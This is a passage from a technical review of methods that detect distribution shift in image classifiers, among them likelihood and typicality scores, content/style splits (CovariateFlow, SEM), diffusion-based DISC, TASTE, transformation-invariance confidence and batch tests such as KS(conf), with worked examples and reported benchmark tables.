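*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* goes further than three groups and focuses on differences within one type of shift, on the grounds that even two kinds of covariate shift can carry different risks and need different responses. For example, a noisy image might need denoising, which wouldn't correct an overexposed one. InputReflector's detector can't make such distinctions because it reduces every image to one distance.

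## Scores that separate an image's content from its style

Several methods try to measure an image's style (how it looks) separately from its content (what it shows). A brightened "7" should then differ from a clean one only in style, while a shirt should also differ in content. InputReflector learns from blurred examples, but these methods rely mainly on an assumption about where style is recorded, such as in fine pixel detail or in the network's first layer. Each assumption holds for only some transformations.

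### Why blurred images can look more probable than normal ones

A generative model learns from unlabelled images how probable any given image is. A detector can then flag images with a low log-likelihood, $\log p(x)$. A normalizing flow, one kind of generative model, turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers $z$ through reversible steps, and computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{dz}{dx}\right|$$

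The first term is the log-probability of $z$ under a simple bell-shaped distribution. The second corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around $x$.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, trained a flow called GLOW on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted copies at five severity levels. The table shows AUROCs, in percent, for using low log-likelihood to distinguish corrupted images from clean ones. A value below 50 means the model usually assigns corrupted images a higher likelihood than clean ones.

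| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 44.3 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Contrast | 39.2 | 20.9 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Brightness | 57.9 | 63.6 | 67.7 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| Saturation | 23.9 | 12.1 | 69.4 | 88.0 | 92.2 |

The flow assigns blurred and low-contrast images a higher probability the more damaged they are. At the strongest blur, it rates the blurred image as less probable than the clean one in only about 5% of pairs. Viviers and colleagues' figures show that brightened images are rated slightly less probable than clean ones, although they write that the flow rates any blurring or colour shift as highly probable. The saturation row reverses between levels 2 and 3, probably because the first two levels weaken the colours and the other three strengthen them.

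They also tested a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. Its score combines the quality of the reconstruction with a measure of how unusual the compressed version is. On images with altered contrast, its AUROC fell from 23.8% at level 1 to 0.0% at level 5. The autoencoder in SAGE had a similar weakness with blurred CIFAR-10 images.

A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model learns only that the differences between neighbouring pixels follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 20. Each difference $d$ then lowers the log-likelihood by $d^2/(2 \cdot 20^2)$, which is 0.5 per pixel in an image with differences of 20. Halving the contrast halves the differences to 10, so the log-likelihood falls by only 0.125 per pixel. Over the 784 pixels of a digit image, the log-likelihood is 294 higher after the change, so the duller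 image has a density $e^{294}$ times as high. A blank frame from a covered lens has no differences, so it gets the highest possible density. Noise increases the differences and lowers the density. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the density unless values are clipped.

Real flows are far more complex, but Viviers and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar bias towards learning correlations between neighbouring pixels more than image content. They also cite findings that flows often give out-of-distribution images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. A threshold on the log-likelihood would therefore accept a blurred "7", as a tolerant monitor should, but it might also accept a smooth picture of something else.

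### Images that are too probable

One remedy is to treat images with an unusually high likelihood as suspicious too. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet nobody expects to see it, because there are so many more sequences with about 60 heads. The negative base-2 logarithm of a sequence's probability, divided by its length, is 0.74 for 100 heads and 0.97 for a sequence with exactly 60. A sequence of $N$ independent draws is typical if this figure is close to the entropy $H$ of the source, here 0.97:

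$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_n) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

This definition is for long sequences, but a runtime monitor has to judge single images. Viviers and colleagues therefore use a substitute from earlier work, the size of the gradient $g(x) = \lVert \nabla_x \log p(x) \rVert$. It measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes when the pixels change slightly, and they treat a large value as a sign that the image is atypical.

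On its own, this score makes the opposite errors. It detects some blur and loss of contrast but rates noisy images as more typical than clean ones. They combine the two measures into a normalized score distance (NSD):

$$\text{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{g(x) - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each measure on clean images. The table gives GLOW's AUROCs in percent, averaged over the five severity levels:

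| Corruption | Log-likelihood | Gradient | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 19.0 | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Contrast | 17.2 | 73.4 | 67.3 |
| Brightness | 66.8 | 39.6 | 59.6 |
| JPEG compression | 42.4 | 84.3 | 58.1 |
| All 19 corruptions | 57.7 | 41.6 | 69.3 |

NSD is the best score overall because its worst failures are less severe than those of the gradient or the log-likelihood alone. But it does worse than the gradient alone on blur, contrast and compression, because the log-likelihood term adds noise as well as information.

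Like SAGE's geometric mean, the absolute values in NSD lose information about the type of alteration. Suppose a blurred photograph is 2 standard deviations above average in log-likelihood and 1 above in gradient, while a noisy one is 2 and 1 below. Both have an NSD of 3. A detector that kept the signs could tell them apart, and GLOW's results suggest that these signs are typical of blur and noise.

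### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Viviers and colleagues also propose a formal definition of content and style. A low-pass filter $l$, in practice a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, splits an image into a coarse part $x_L = l(x)$ and a fine part $x_H = x - l(x)$. With $P$ for the training images and $\hat P$ for the new ones, the definitions are:

| Shift | Coarse part | Fine part, given the coarse part |
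|---|---|---|
| Semantic | $P(X_L) \neq \hat P(X_L)$ | $P(X_H \mid X_L) \approx \hat P(X_H \mid X_L)$ |
| Covariate | $P(X_L) \approx \hat P(X_L)$ | $P(X_H \mid X_L) \neq \hat P(X_H \mid X_L)$ |

The definitions place content in the coarse part and style in the fine detail. A thin line shows how well this works. Suppose a vertical line one pixel wide has the value 100 on a black background. The table follows the pixel at the centre of the line through five versions of the image:

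| Version | Pixel value | Coarse part | Fine part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Blurred, $\sigma = 1$ | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Blurred, $\sigma = 3$ | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| Brightened by 100 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Contrast halved | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Light blur fits the definition of covariate shift fairly well, since it shrinks the fine part by 80% and the coarse part by 30%. At a blur of 3, the coarse part shrinks by two thirds, and the definition no longer holds. Broad shapes keep their coarse part under heavier blur than a thin line does, so the limit depends on the image.

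Brightening, by contrast, adds 100 to the coarse part and leaves the fine part unchanged, which the definitions call semantic shift. The phrase "given the coarse part" can make the definition work for some photographs. A camera usually records more noise in bright areas than in dark ones, so a brightened dark area has too little noise for its new brightness. This doesn't help with a drawn digit on a uniform background, which has no such noise. Halving the contrast changes both parts, so it fits neither definition.

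New classes don't always fit the definition either. A shirt differs from a "7" in its coarse shape, as the definition requires, but its fabric also has fine detail that digits lack. Two breeds of cat may have the same coarse shape and differ mainly in the pattern of their fur, in which case the filter would put the difference in content into the style part.

Viviers and colleagues use the split to build a detector, CovariateFlow, which is a normalizing flow with fewer than a million parameters. It trains only on clean images and learns the log-probability of the fine part given the coarse part, $\log p(x_H \mid x_L)$. With NSD as the score, its average AUROC was 74.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 72.3% on corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes, compared with 69.3% and 64.5% for GLOW.

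The results by corruption largely match the thin-line example. At the lowest severity, CovariateFlow was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 50.1% for Gaussian blur, 55.3% for contrast and 50.6% for brightness. At the highest severity, its AUROC reached 89.4% for blur and 95.9% for contrast, but only 68.0% for brightness. Its average for brightness, 57.9%, was slightly below GLOW's.

CovariateFlow could warn an operator that a camera has gone out of focus, but it can't by itself tell a change in style from a change in content. Viviers and colleagues report that it also distinguishes SVHN from CIFAR-10, so SVHN's house numbers raise its score too. A system that had to accept blurred photographs and reject house numbers would need a second score for content.

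### SEM and the division by style

Yang and colleagues build a content score for full-spectrum detection, the task of rejecting new classes while accepting transformed images of known ones. Their starting point is that a network's embedding contains both content and style, while its first layer contains mostly style. If the two are independent, the probability of the embedding is the product of a content probability and a style probability, and dividing by the style probability leaves only the content. With $f(x)$ for the embedding and $s(x)$ for the style, their score is

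$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log \frac{p(f(x))}{p(s(x))} = \log p(f(x)) - \log p(s(x))$$

The method has four steps:

1. The first layer produces a grid of responses for each small pattern that it has learned, such as an edge. For each grid, Yang and colleagues take the mean and the standard deviation. The list of these numbers is $s(x)$.
2. They reduce long lists to 50 numbers and fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training images. The mixture has one component per class for the embedding and three for the style.
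3. They fine-tune the network for ten rounds. This makes the styles of the training images more alike and pushes away the styles of artificial images, which they make with methods such as Mixup, a blend of two training images.
4. They fit the mixtures again, compute SEM for each new image, and reject images with a low score.

Four images with invented values show how the subtraction works:

| Image | $\log p(f(x))$ | $\log p(s(x))$ | SEM |
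|---|---|---|---|
| Clean "7" | −40 | −15 | −25 |
| Brightened "7" | −60 | −34 | −26 |
| Shirt on a black background | −58 | −17 | −41 |
| Colour photograph of a forest | −85 | −55 | −30 |

The brightened "7" looks slightly less familiar than the shirt by the embedding alone. Its style is also improbable, so the subtraction raises its score to the level of the clean "7". The shirt's style is ordinary, so its score stays low. A threshold of −35 would accept both sevens and reject the shirt, but it would also accept the forest, because the subtraction counts most of the forest's unfamiliarity as style and cancels it.

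Yang and colleagues tested SEM on images of the training classes from different sources. For a digit classifier trained on MNIST, SEM should accept images from MNIST's test set, USPS (another collection of handwritten digits) and SVHN. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it should accept CIFAR-10 test images, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of SEM, maximum class probability and the Mahalanobis score. notMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

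| Training set | OOD set | Maximum probability | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | notMNIST | 32.5 | 79.1 | 96.7 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 39.7 | 60.4 | 80.2 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 52.2 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 67.0 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 73.8 | 80.3 | 79.4 |

SEM is much better than the other scores on letters and clothing, which resemble MNIST in style. On CIFAR-10 its advantage is small or absent. The MNIST results depend heavily on house numbers, which make up 26,032 of the 45,330 images the detector should accept. The MNIST test includes no blurred or brightened digits, so CIFAR-10-C is the only part of the two tests that contains the transformations at issue.

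The CIFAR-10 results look worse at a usable threshold. When the detector accepts 95% of the known-class images, it also accepts 87.0% of the CIFAR-100 images and 99.7% of the MNIST digits. With the digit classifier, it also accepts 10.9% of the letters and 68.6% of the clothing images.

Testing SEM's terms separately suggests that splitting content from style contributes less than the idea implies. On the two OOD sets closest to MNIST, the embedding term alone reached an average AUROC of 87.3%, and subtracting the style term raised it to 88.5%. Most of SEM's lead over the other detectors on those sets therefore comes from how it models the embedding and from fine-tuning. On the four more distant sets, the subtraction raised the AUROC more, from 60.8% to 69.7%, but the style term alone reached 72.6%.

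Tolerating changes in style lowers SEM's scores when there are no transformed images to accept. SEM scored 95.0% at separating MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, compared with 99.4% for maximum class probability, and only 77.3% at separating MNIST from photographs of textures. The style term alone scored 99.9% on both. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual benchmark tests the wrong thing.

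Yang and colleagues trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and treated X-rays from two other sources as images to accept. SEM separated these from bone X-rays and CT scans with an average AUROC of 97.2%, compared with 80.0% for Mahalanobis. When separating them from CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like X-rays, SEM reached only 52.5%, compared with 77.1% for Mahalanobis.

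SEM's assumption about style suits brightening, which changes the average response of the first layer, but works poorly for a sideways shift. Means and standard deviations over a grid ignore position, so moving a "7" by 5 pixels leaves its style term almost unchanged. If the embedding changes, SEM treats the whole change as content and may reject a sharp digit. Zoom has the same problem to some extent, because it changes the shapes in the image as well as the balance of edges and flat areas. The independence of content and style is also doubtful for digits, since an "8" has more white pixels than a "1", so a digit's class affects its style.

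Yang and colleagues use SEM only to accept or reject an image. Keeping the two terms separate would allow a three-way decision. In the invented example, images with SEM below −35 would be classified as OOD, those with higher SEM and a style term below −25 as transformed, and the rest as normal. This rule is untested, and it would still misclassify the forest as a transformed digit.

### Diffusion trajectories

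*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the idea of keeping measurements separate. Its method, DISC, describes each image with many numbers and uses them to detect a shift and identify its type.

DISC relies on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. Weak noise hides only fine detail, so removing it tests whether the model can restore texture. Strong noise hides everything but the coarse layout, so the model must rebuild the rest from what it learned in training. DISC works as follows:

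1. Train a diffusion model on in-distribution images.
2. Add noise of strength $\sigma$ to a new image, giving $x_\sigma$, and let the model produce a denoised estimate $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$.
3. Compare the two with several measures $d^{(m)}$, which gives the numbers $\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}(x_\sigma, D_\sigma(x_\sigma))$.
4. Repeat for several strengths and put all the numbers into one list.

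The measures for images cover squared pixel error, perceptual difference measured by another network (LPIPS), similarity of local brightness, contrast and structure (SSIM), the stability of the model's inner layers under small changes, and statistics of texture and frequency. Six measures at ten noise levels would give 60 numbers per image. The measures complement each other. With a model trained on butterfly photographs, SSIM separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from normal ones, while LPIPS reacted strongly to CIFAR images but hardly at all to blacked-out pixels.

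The paper supports its design with a proof that no single score can separate all shifts. For example, suppose images A and B both have a score of 1, C and D both have a score of 2, and each makes up a quarter of the training data. One new source produces A and C 10% of the time each, and B and D 40% each. A second new source swaps these percentages. The training data and both new sources produce each score half the time, so an alarm based on the score goes off equally often for all three.

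The proof is correct, but it shows only that indistinguishable sources exist. It doesn't show that blurred digits and shirts are among them. The same construction works for a list of numbers whenever different images can share the same list, so the proof doesn't show that DISC's longer description is enough, and the practical case depends on the experiments.

The tests use five groups of shifted images for each training set. For CIFAR-10, the groups are flipped images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, images with small changes designed to fool the classifier, butterflies, and MNIST digits. For ImageNet, they are CIFAR-10, MNIST, and three variants of ImageNet, one of which contains blur, brightness and other corruptions. The researchers measured how often a method assigns an image to the correct group, first by clustering without labels and then with a small network trained on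 labelled examples. The table shows the accuracy in percent. Guessing would give about 20% if the groups are equal in size.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, labelled examples | ImageNet, clustering | ImageNet, labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 41.6 | 43.1 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.4 | 49.6 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Ten existing scores together | 49.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 | 33.7 |
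| Diffusion model, squared error only | 39.7 | 38.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |
| DISC | 51.2 | 71.3 | 47.8 | 62.0 |

DISC is clearly ahead of every alternative on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it beats a network that combines ten ordinary scores by only half a point, well within the variation between runs. Keeping several numbers helped on both datasets, but taking them from a diffusion model made much difference only on ImageNet. When the task was just to tell shifted images from normal ones, DISC's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.6%, slightly below Mahalanobis at 84.2%. On ImageNet, DISC averaged 74.0%, while the best of the ten scores reached 65.3%.

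The CIFAR-10 test also partly supports the idea of two thresholds. With three different scores, the flipped images and those designed to fool the classifier lay closer to the normal images than the butterflies and digits did, but the groups overlapped heavily.

DISC assumes that a change of style alters how well the model restores an image at some noise level. Brightening may break this assumption. If the training photographs already vary in brightness, a brighter one can be easy to restore. The DISC tests don't include brightened CIFAR-10 images, but Viviers and colleagues tested the reconstruction error of a diffusion model on them. They measured LPIPS and squared error together after weak noise, and LPIPS alone after stronger noise:

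| Corruption | AUROC after weak noise | AUROC after stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 64.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| Fog | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Contrast | 47.2 | 50.4 |
| Brightness | 51.5 | 47.4 |

The difference between the columns is a good reason to use several noise levels. However, both columns are near chance for contrast and brightness, and more levels of the same measurements may not help. DISC's texture and structure measures might help, though they also compare an image with its own reconstruction.

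DISC runs the diffusion model several times per image, and the paper compares the computation required to that of averaging many networks. DISC also needs labelled examples of each type of shift to get its better results, and developers have these for blur but not for every object that might appear in front of a camera.

### TASTE

A monitor could also ignore any change that does not matter to the classifier. This is the aim of TASTE, the method that Kozyra and Reinert tested on shifted and rotated digits. It combines two directions in the space of images: the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest and the direction in which images become more probable. With $f$ for the classifier's output and $p$ for the distribution of training images, the score is based on

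$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x)^{T}\, \nabla f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ records how the output changes with each pixel, and $\nabla \log p$ records how the log-likelihood does. The Laplacian $\Delta f$ adds up the second derivatives and measures how the output curves. The expression is called a Stein operator, after a statistical method for comparing distributions. Its average over the training distribution is zero. For images from another distribution $q$, the average is

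$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\nabla f(x)^{T}\, \nabla \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

This is large only when the shift points in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive.

Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with points in two dimensions. The training points follow a standard bell-shaped distribution around (0, 0), and the task is to predict $x_2 - x_1$. For a perfect predictor, the operator gives $x_1 - x_2$. Moving all points by a distance of 10 in the direction (1, 1) adds about 7.1 to both coordinates, which leaves the correct predictions unchanged and the operator's average at zero. Moving them by 10 in the direction (1, −1) raises the operator's average to about 14.1. The log-likelihood falls by 50 on average in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the harmless shift from the harmful one. In their experiment with a small trained network, the operator's average and the prediction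 error peaked in the same directions.

For images, $p$ is unknown, so a diffusion model estimates $\nabla \log p$ at a slightly noisy version of the image. The method uses the probability of the predicted class as $f$ and estimates the Laplacian by random sampling. To correct for errors in the diffusion model, Kozyra and Reinert subtract the operator's average on the training images, which leaves a residual $r(x)$. They flag an image if $|r(x)|$ exceeds a threshold computed from held-out training images. As printed, this threshold is a percentile of $r$, not of $|r|$. If residuals were symmetric around zero, a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal images would flag about 10%.

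On MNIST, the residual stayed near zero when the digits were shifted but grew as they were rotated and accuracy fell. Likelihood scores did not distinguish shifts from rotations. This is the clearest evidence for the method, but it comes from a network that shifts barely affected. The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear. The table shows AUROCs in percent for flagging different kinds of image. Adversarial images contain small changes designed to cause errors.

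| Detector | Adversarial images | CIFAR-10-C | Foreign datasets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 35.8 | 61.2 | 80.3 | 57.5 |
| Energy score | 35.5 | 62.6 | 85.2 | 58.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2 | 58.8 | 81.9 | 60.6 |
| TASTE | 61.4 | 61.9 | 76.5 | 63.0 |

TASTE has the highest overall average because it does better on adversarial images. On foreign datasets its AUROC is lower than the others', but its false positive rate at 95% TPR is the lowest, at 56.8% compared with 66.8% for the energy score. On corrupted images it scores about the same as detectors that use no information about the task. The average for corrupted images combines those the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong. A direct test of TASTE's purpose would compare its scores for the two groups.

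The method needed changes for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Kozyra and Reinert dropped the Laplacian because estimating it well took too much computation. In an extended version, they computed the response for every class and summed the most extreme 5% at each end. This raised the overall AUROC from 72.2% to 79.9%, compared with 76.1% for Mahalanobis. On foreign datasets, the extended version reached 84.9%, while the best other detector reached 94.3%. The extended version took 124 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for maximum class probability.

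The operator is a sum over pixels, so it can also produce a map of where an image is unusual. On photographs of industrial products with marked defects, the maps identified defective pixels with an AUROC of 86.8% for textured surfaces and 61.2% for objects, although neither network had trained on such photographs. A map might show a human operator whether an alteration covers the whole picture or one spot, but the maps for objects are too inaccurate to rely on.

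TASTE counts a style change as harmless if the classifier is insensitive to it, so the boundary between harmless and harmful shifts depends on the classifier. A rotated "7" that a person can read still counts as a harmful shift if the network misclassifies it. Like SelfChecker's alarm, a large residual can indicate a wrong prediction but doesn't show whether the image belongs to any of the ten digit classes.

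Confident errors could be harder to detect. The gradient of a class probability $f$ contains the factor $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.056 at 94% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. If a digit classifier is almost certain that a shirt is a "1", both parts of the operator can be close to zero, and the shirt may get the same residual as a clean digit. The other classes don't help, because their probabilities are also nearly constant. Using logits instead of probabilities would remove this factor, but that would be a different detector from the one in the CIFAR-10 table.

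## Checks that use altered copies of the image or several images

A monitor can gather more evidence by classifying altered copies of the input, which show how easily the classifier's answer changes. It can also classify other images that arrive around the same time, which can show whether the camera has a problem.

### Classifying altered copies

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, start from the idea that a correct answer should usually survive changes that don't affect what an image shows, while a wrong answer is more likely to change. Their method needs only the classifier's logits:

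1. Make five copies of the image. One is flipped left to right, one is blurred horizontally over 3 pixels, one is grey, one has its contrast raised by a factor of 1.3, and one has its mid-tones brightened slightly by gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to the power 0.85.
2. Classify the original and the copies.
3. Sort the classes by their logits for the original, and list each copy's logits in that same order. Keep only the first 5 classes for a ten-class classifier, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet.
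4. Feed all these numbers, 30 for a ten-class classifier, to a small network that estimates the probability that the classifier's answer for the original is wrong.

The small network is trained on images held out from the classifier's training, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images.

Suppose a classifier knows only the digits "7", "1" and "9", and gives two images the same probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Maximum class probability can't separate them. After blurring, the first image gets 75%, 19% and 6%, and the second gets 30%, 60% and 10%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of this change, with $p$ for the original's probabilities and $q$ for the copy's:

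$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is 0.007 for the first image and 0.54 for the second, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag only the second. The small network takes the logits as input instead. For the second image these might be 2.8, 1.1 and 0.0 for the original, then 1.8, 2.5 and 0.7 for the blurred copy. The fifth number is the largest of the copy's three, so the copy is classified as "1".

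Comparing the original with one copy by this divergence was no better than maximum class probability. On STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, the AUROC for finding misclassified images was 80.9% with the flipped copy, 79.7% with the blurred one and 70.8% with the grey one, against 80.7% for maximum class probability. Combining all the logits worked better:

| Training set | Classifier's accuracy | Maximum class probability | Small network, original only | Small network, original and copies |
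|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 71.8% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.8% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet | 81% | not reported | 86.6% | 87.5% |

The last three columns are AUROCs. The copies add 3.2 points on STL-10 but only 0.9 on ImageNet, and they require five extra passes through the classifier. The time these passes take depends on the hardware. In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2019) measured 12.2 milliseconds for one image and 34.1 for a batch of ten with ResNet50 on a powerful graphics processor, so six versions in one batch should take less than three times as long as one. On a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very small computer, even the compact network MobileNet25 took 0.68 seconds per image, so six passes would take about four seconds.

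### Likely error or unknown class

Bahat and Shakhnarovich also mixed STL-10 photographs with equal numbers of images from SVHN or CIFAR-100. When they trained the small network only on STL-10 images, it could learn only what ordinary mistakes look like, and its AUROC on SVHN was 82.5%, barely better than the 81.8% for maximum class probability. Adding CIFAR-100 images to the training raised it to 89.8%. When they tested on CIFAR-100 and added SVHN images to the training instead, the AUROC rose from 81.8% to 86.0%. Foreign images therefore seem to produce somewhat different logits from ordinary mistakes, and a network with separate outputs for "mistake" and "unknown class" might learn to tell them apart.

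Their experiments can't show whether it would, because they counted misclassified STL-10 images as unknown too. This makes sense for a system that should reject every answer likely to be wrong, but it gives a misread "7" and a shirt the same label. The problem is largest in their test with new classes from the same dataset, where they trained a classifier on eight of the ten STL-10 classes and treated the other two as unknown. Averaged over ten choices of the two classes, the copies raised the AUROC from 71.6% to 76.2%. But the classifier was only 57.4% accurate on the known classes. If all ten classes were equally common in the test, about 34% of the images were mistakes on known classes and 20% showed unknown ones, so better detection of ordinary mistakes could account for the whole gain.

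An out-of-distribution input can also get the same answer on its altered copies. NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five networks that Sun and Lampert tested, classified every image made of random black and white pixels as "window screen", with higher average confidence than it had on normal photographs. Flipping such an image produces another random pattern, and greyscale conversion, gamma correction and a contrast increase leave pure black and white unchanged, so only the blurred copy could reveal a problem.

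### When the input is already altered

Bahat and Shakhnarovich did not test blurred or brightened inputs, but their blurred copy probably becomes less informative as the input gets blurrier. When one blur follows another, their variances add. If the 3-pixel blur used to make the copy weights its pixels equally, its standard deviation is about 0.8 pixels, which noticeably changes a sharp image. If the input already has a blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the horizontal blur increases to only about 3.1, so the copy looks almost the same and probably gets the same answer, right or wrong. The other copies may still help, since flipping a blurred truck changes it as much as flipping a sharp one.

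Each of InputReflector's transformed images is at its crash degree, so it is probably close to the point where the classifier's answer changes, and a small further alteration may restore the right answer. A check for instability would therefore probably work better on these images than on images from a camera that is badly out of focus.

The copies also have to suit the dataset. On MNIST, a flipped "7" is no longer a "7", and greyscale conversion does nothing. Higher contrast and gamma correction change only the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. Of the five alterations, only blur would be much use on a clean digit.

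### Comparing a batch with normal operation

Sun and Lampert show that a single confidence value is weak evidence of whether an image is unfamiliar. They ran five ImageNet-trained networks on photographs of ten animal species outside ImageNet's classes, and measured the total variation distance between the confidences on these photographs and on normal ones. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For any test of one confidence value, it is also the largest possible gap between the share of unfamiliar images caught and the share of normal images wrongly flagged. The distance was below 0.2 for all five networks, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of normal images can catch at most 25% of the photographs of new species.

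KS(conf), their method, looks at a batch of images instead. During calibration it records the confidences of images from normal operation. It then replaces each new confidence $Z$ with $Z'$, the approximate share of calibration confidences below it. In normal operation, the values of $Z'$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a batch of $m$ images with $Z'$ sorted from smallest to largest, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest departure from an even spread:

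$$\text{KS} = \max_{k=1,\dots,m}\ \max\left(Z'_k - \frac{k-1}{m},\ \frac{k}{m} - Z'_k\right)$$

Suppose five images have $Z'$ values of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. All five lie in the lower half, where only about half should be, and the statistic is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. For a batch of five and a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.67, so there is no alarm. If ten images have the same values, each occurring twice, the statistic is still 0.50, but the threshold is now 0.49 and the test raises an alarm. For large batches the threshold is about

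$$\theta_\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(\alpha/2)}{2m}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate. Four times as many images halve the threshold, so a larger batch can reveal a smaller change without more false alarms. A system that ran the test once an hour at a rate of 1% would raise a false alarm about every four days.

With batches of 1,000 images and a false alarm rate of 1%, KS(conf) detected every set of new animals in every batch, for all five networks. A test that only checked whether the average confidence was too low missed four of the ten species completely. One was the bobcat, on which the networks were more confident than on normal photographs. KS(conf) also detects increases in confidence because it reacts to any change in the distribution of confidence scores.

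### How image changes move confidence

Sun and Lampert also simulated camera faults on 100,000 ImageNet test images. The table compares SqueezeNet, whose confidence reacted most to mild blur and overexposure, with NASNetAlarge, whose confidence reacted least overall. The AUROCs measure how well low confidence detects altered images. "Batch" is the smallest batch size tried at which KS(conf) flagged all 10,000 test batches, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

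| Alteration | SqueezeNet: AUROC | SqueezeNet: batch | NASNetAlarge: AUROC | NASNetAlarge: batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, $\sigma = 1$ | 69% | 300 | 55% | 3,000 |
| Blur, $\sigma = 5$ | 97% | 10 | 84% | 30 |
| Overexposure, factor 1/2 | 71% | 100 | 50% | over 10,000 |
| Overexposure, factor 1/5 | 79% | 50 | 54% | 3,000 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 50$ | 76% | 100 | 58% | 1,000 |
| Rotation by 90° | 70% | 300 | 62% | 300 |

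Overexposure here moves every pixel towards white, so a factor of 1/5 changes a black pixel to 204 and a pixel of 150 to 234. NASNetAlarge's confidence barely changes, although most people would notice the difference at once. Sun and Lampert measured only confidence for these images, so the network may still be wrong more often. A network with steadier confidence can therefore be harder to monitor.

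Confidence doesn't always fall as the damage grows. ResNet50's AUROC rose to 93% at a blur of 6 and fell back to 88% at 10, so some of the most blurred images got high confidence again. NASNetAlarge's AUROC was 88% when 60% of the pixels were stuck at black or white, but only 55% at 80%. This is another reason to check the whole distribution of confidences, and it means the statistic can't measure how badly the camera is damaged.

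An alarm from KS(conf) doesn't identify its cause. The earlier preprint, also titled *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018), adds a step that picks out suspicious images for a person to look at. It divides the range of $Z'$ into equal bins and shows the operator images from the fullest one. For a batch of 1,000 images and 10 to show, it uses 100 bins, which hold about 10 images each in normal operation. If one bin holds 40, about 30 of them are probably unexpected, so about three quarters of the images shown should be too. In tests with mixtures of familiar photographs and new animals, this selection always contained more new animals than a random one. Choosing the ten least confident images worked well for bats but did worse than random selection for bobcats. The operator could then see whether the selected images are blurred or show something new.

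### Conformal detectors

Conformal detectors also compare new images with a calibration set, but they can use any score of unfamiliarity. The p-value of an image is the share of calibration images with a score at least as high. An alarm whenever this share is below 5% would wrongly flag about 5% of normal images. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, simulated a car whose camera delivers 20 images a second, which would mean about one false alarm per second. They therefore combine $N$ p-values into one number, called a simple mixture martingale:

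$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_k^{\,\varepsilon - 1}\, d\varepsilon$$

$M$ becomes large only if the p-values are small overall. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an $M$ of about 0.2. If one of them drops to 0.01, $M$ is still only about 0.4, although that image alone would have triggered the 5% alarm. Ten p-values of 0.05 give an $M$ of about 2,100.

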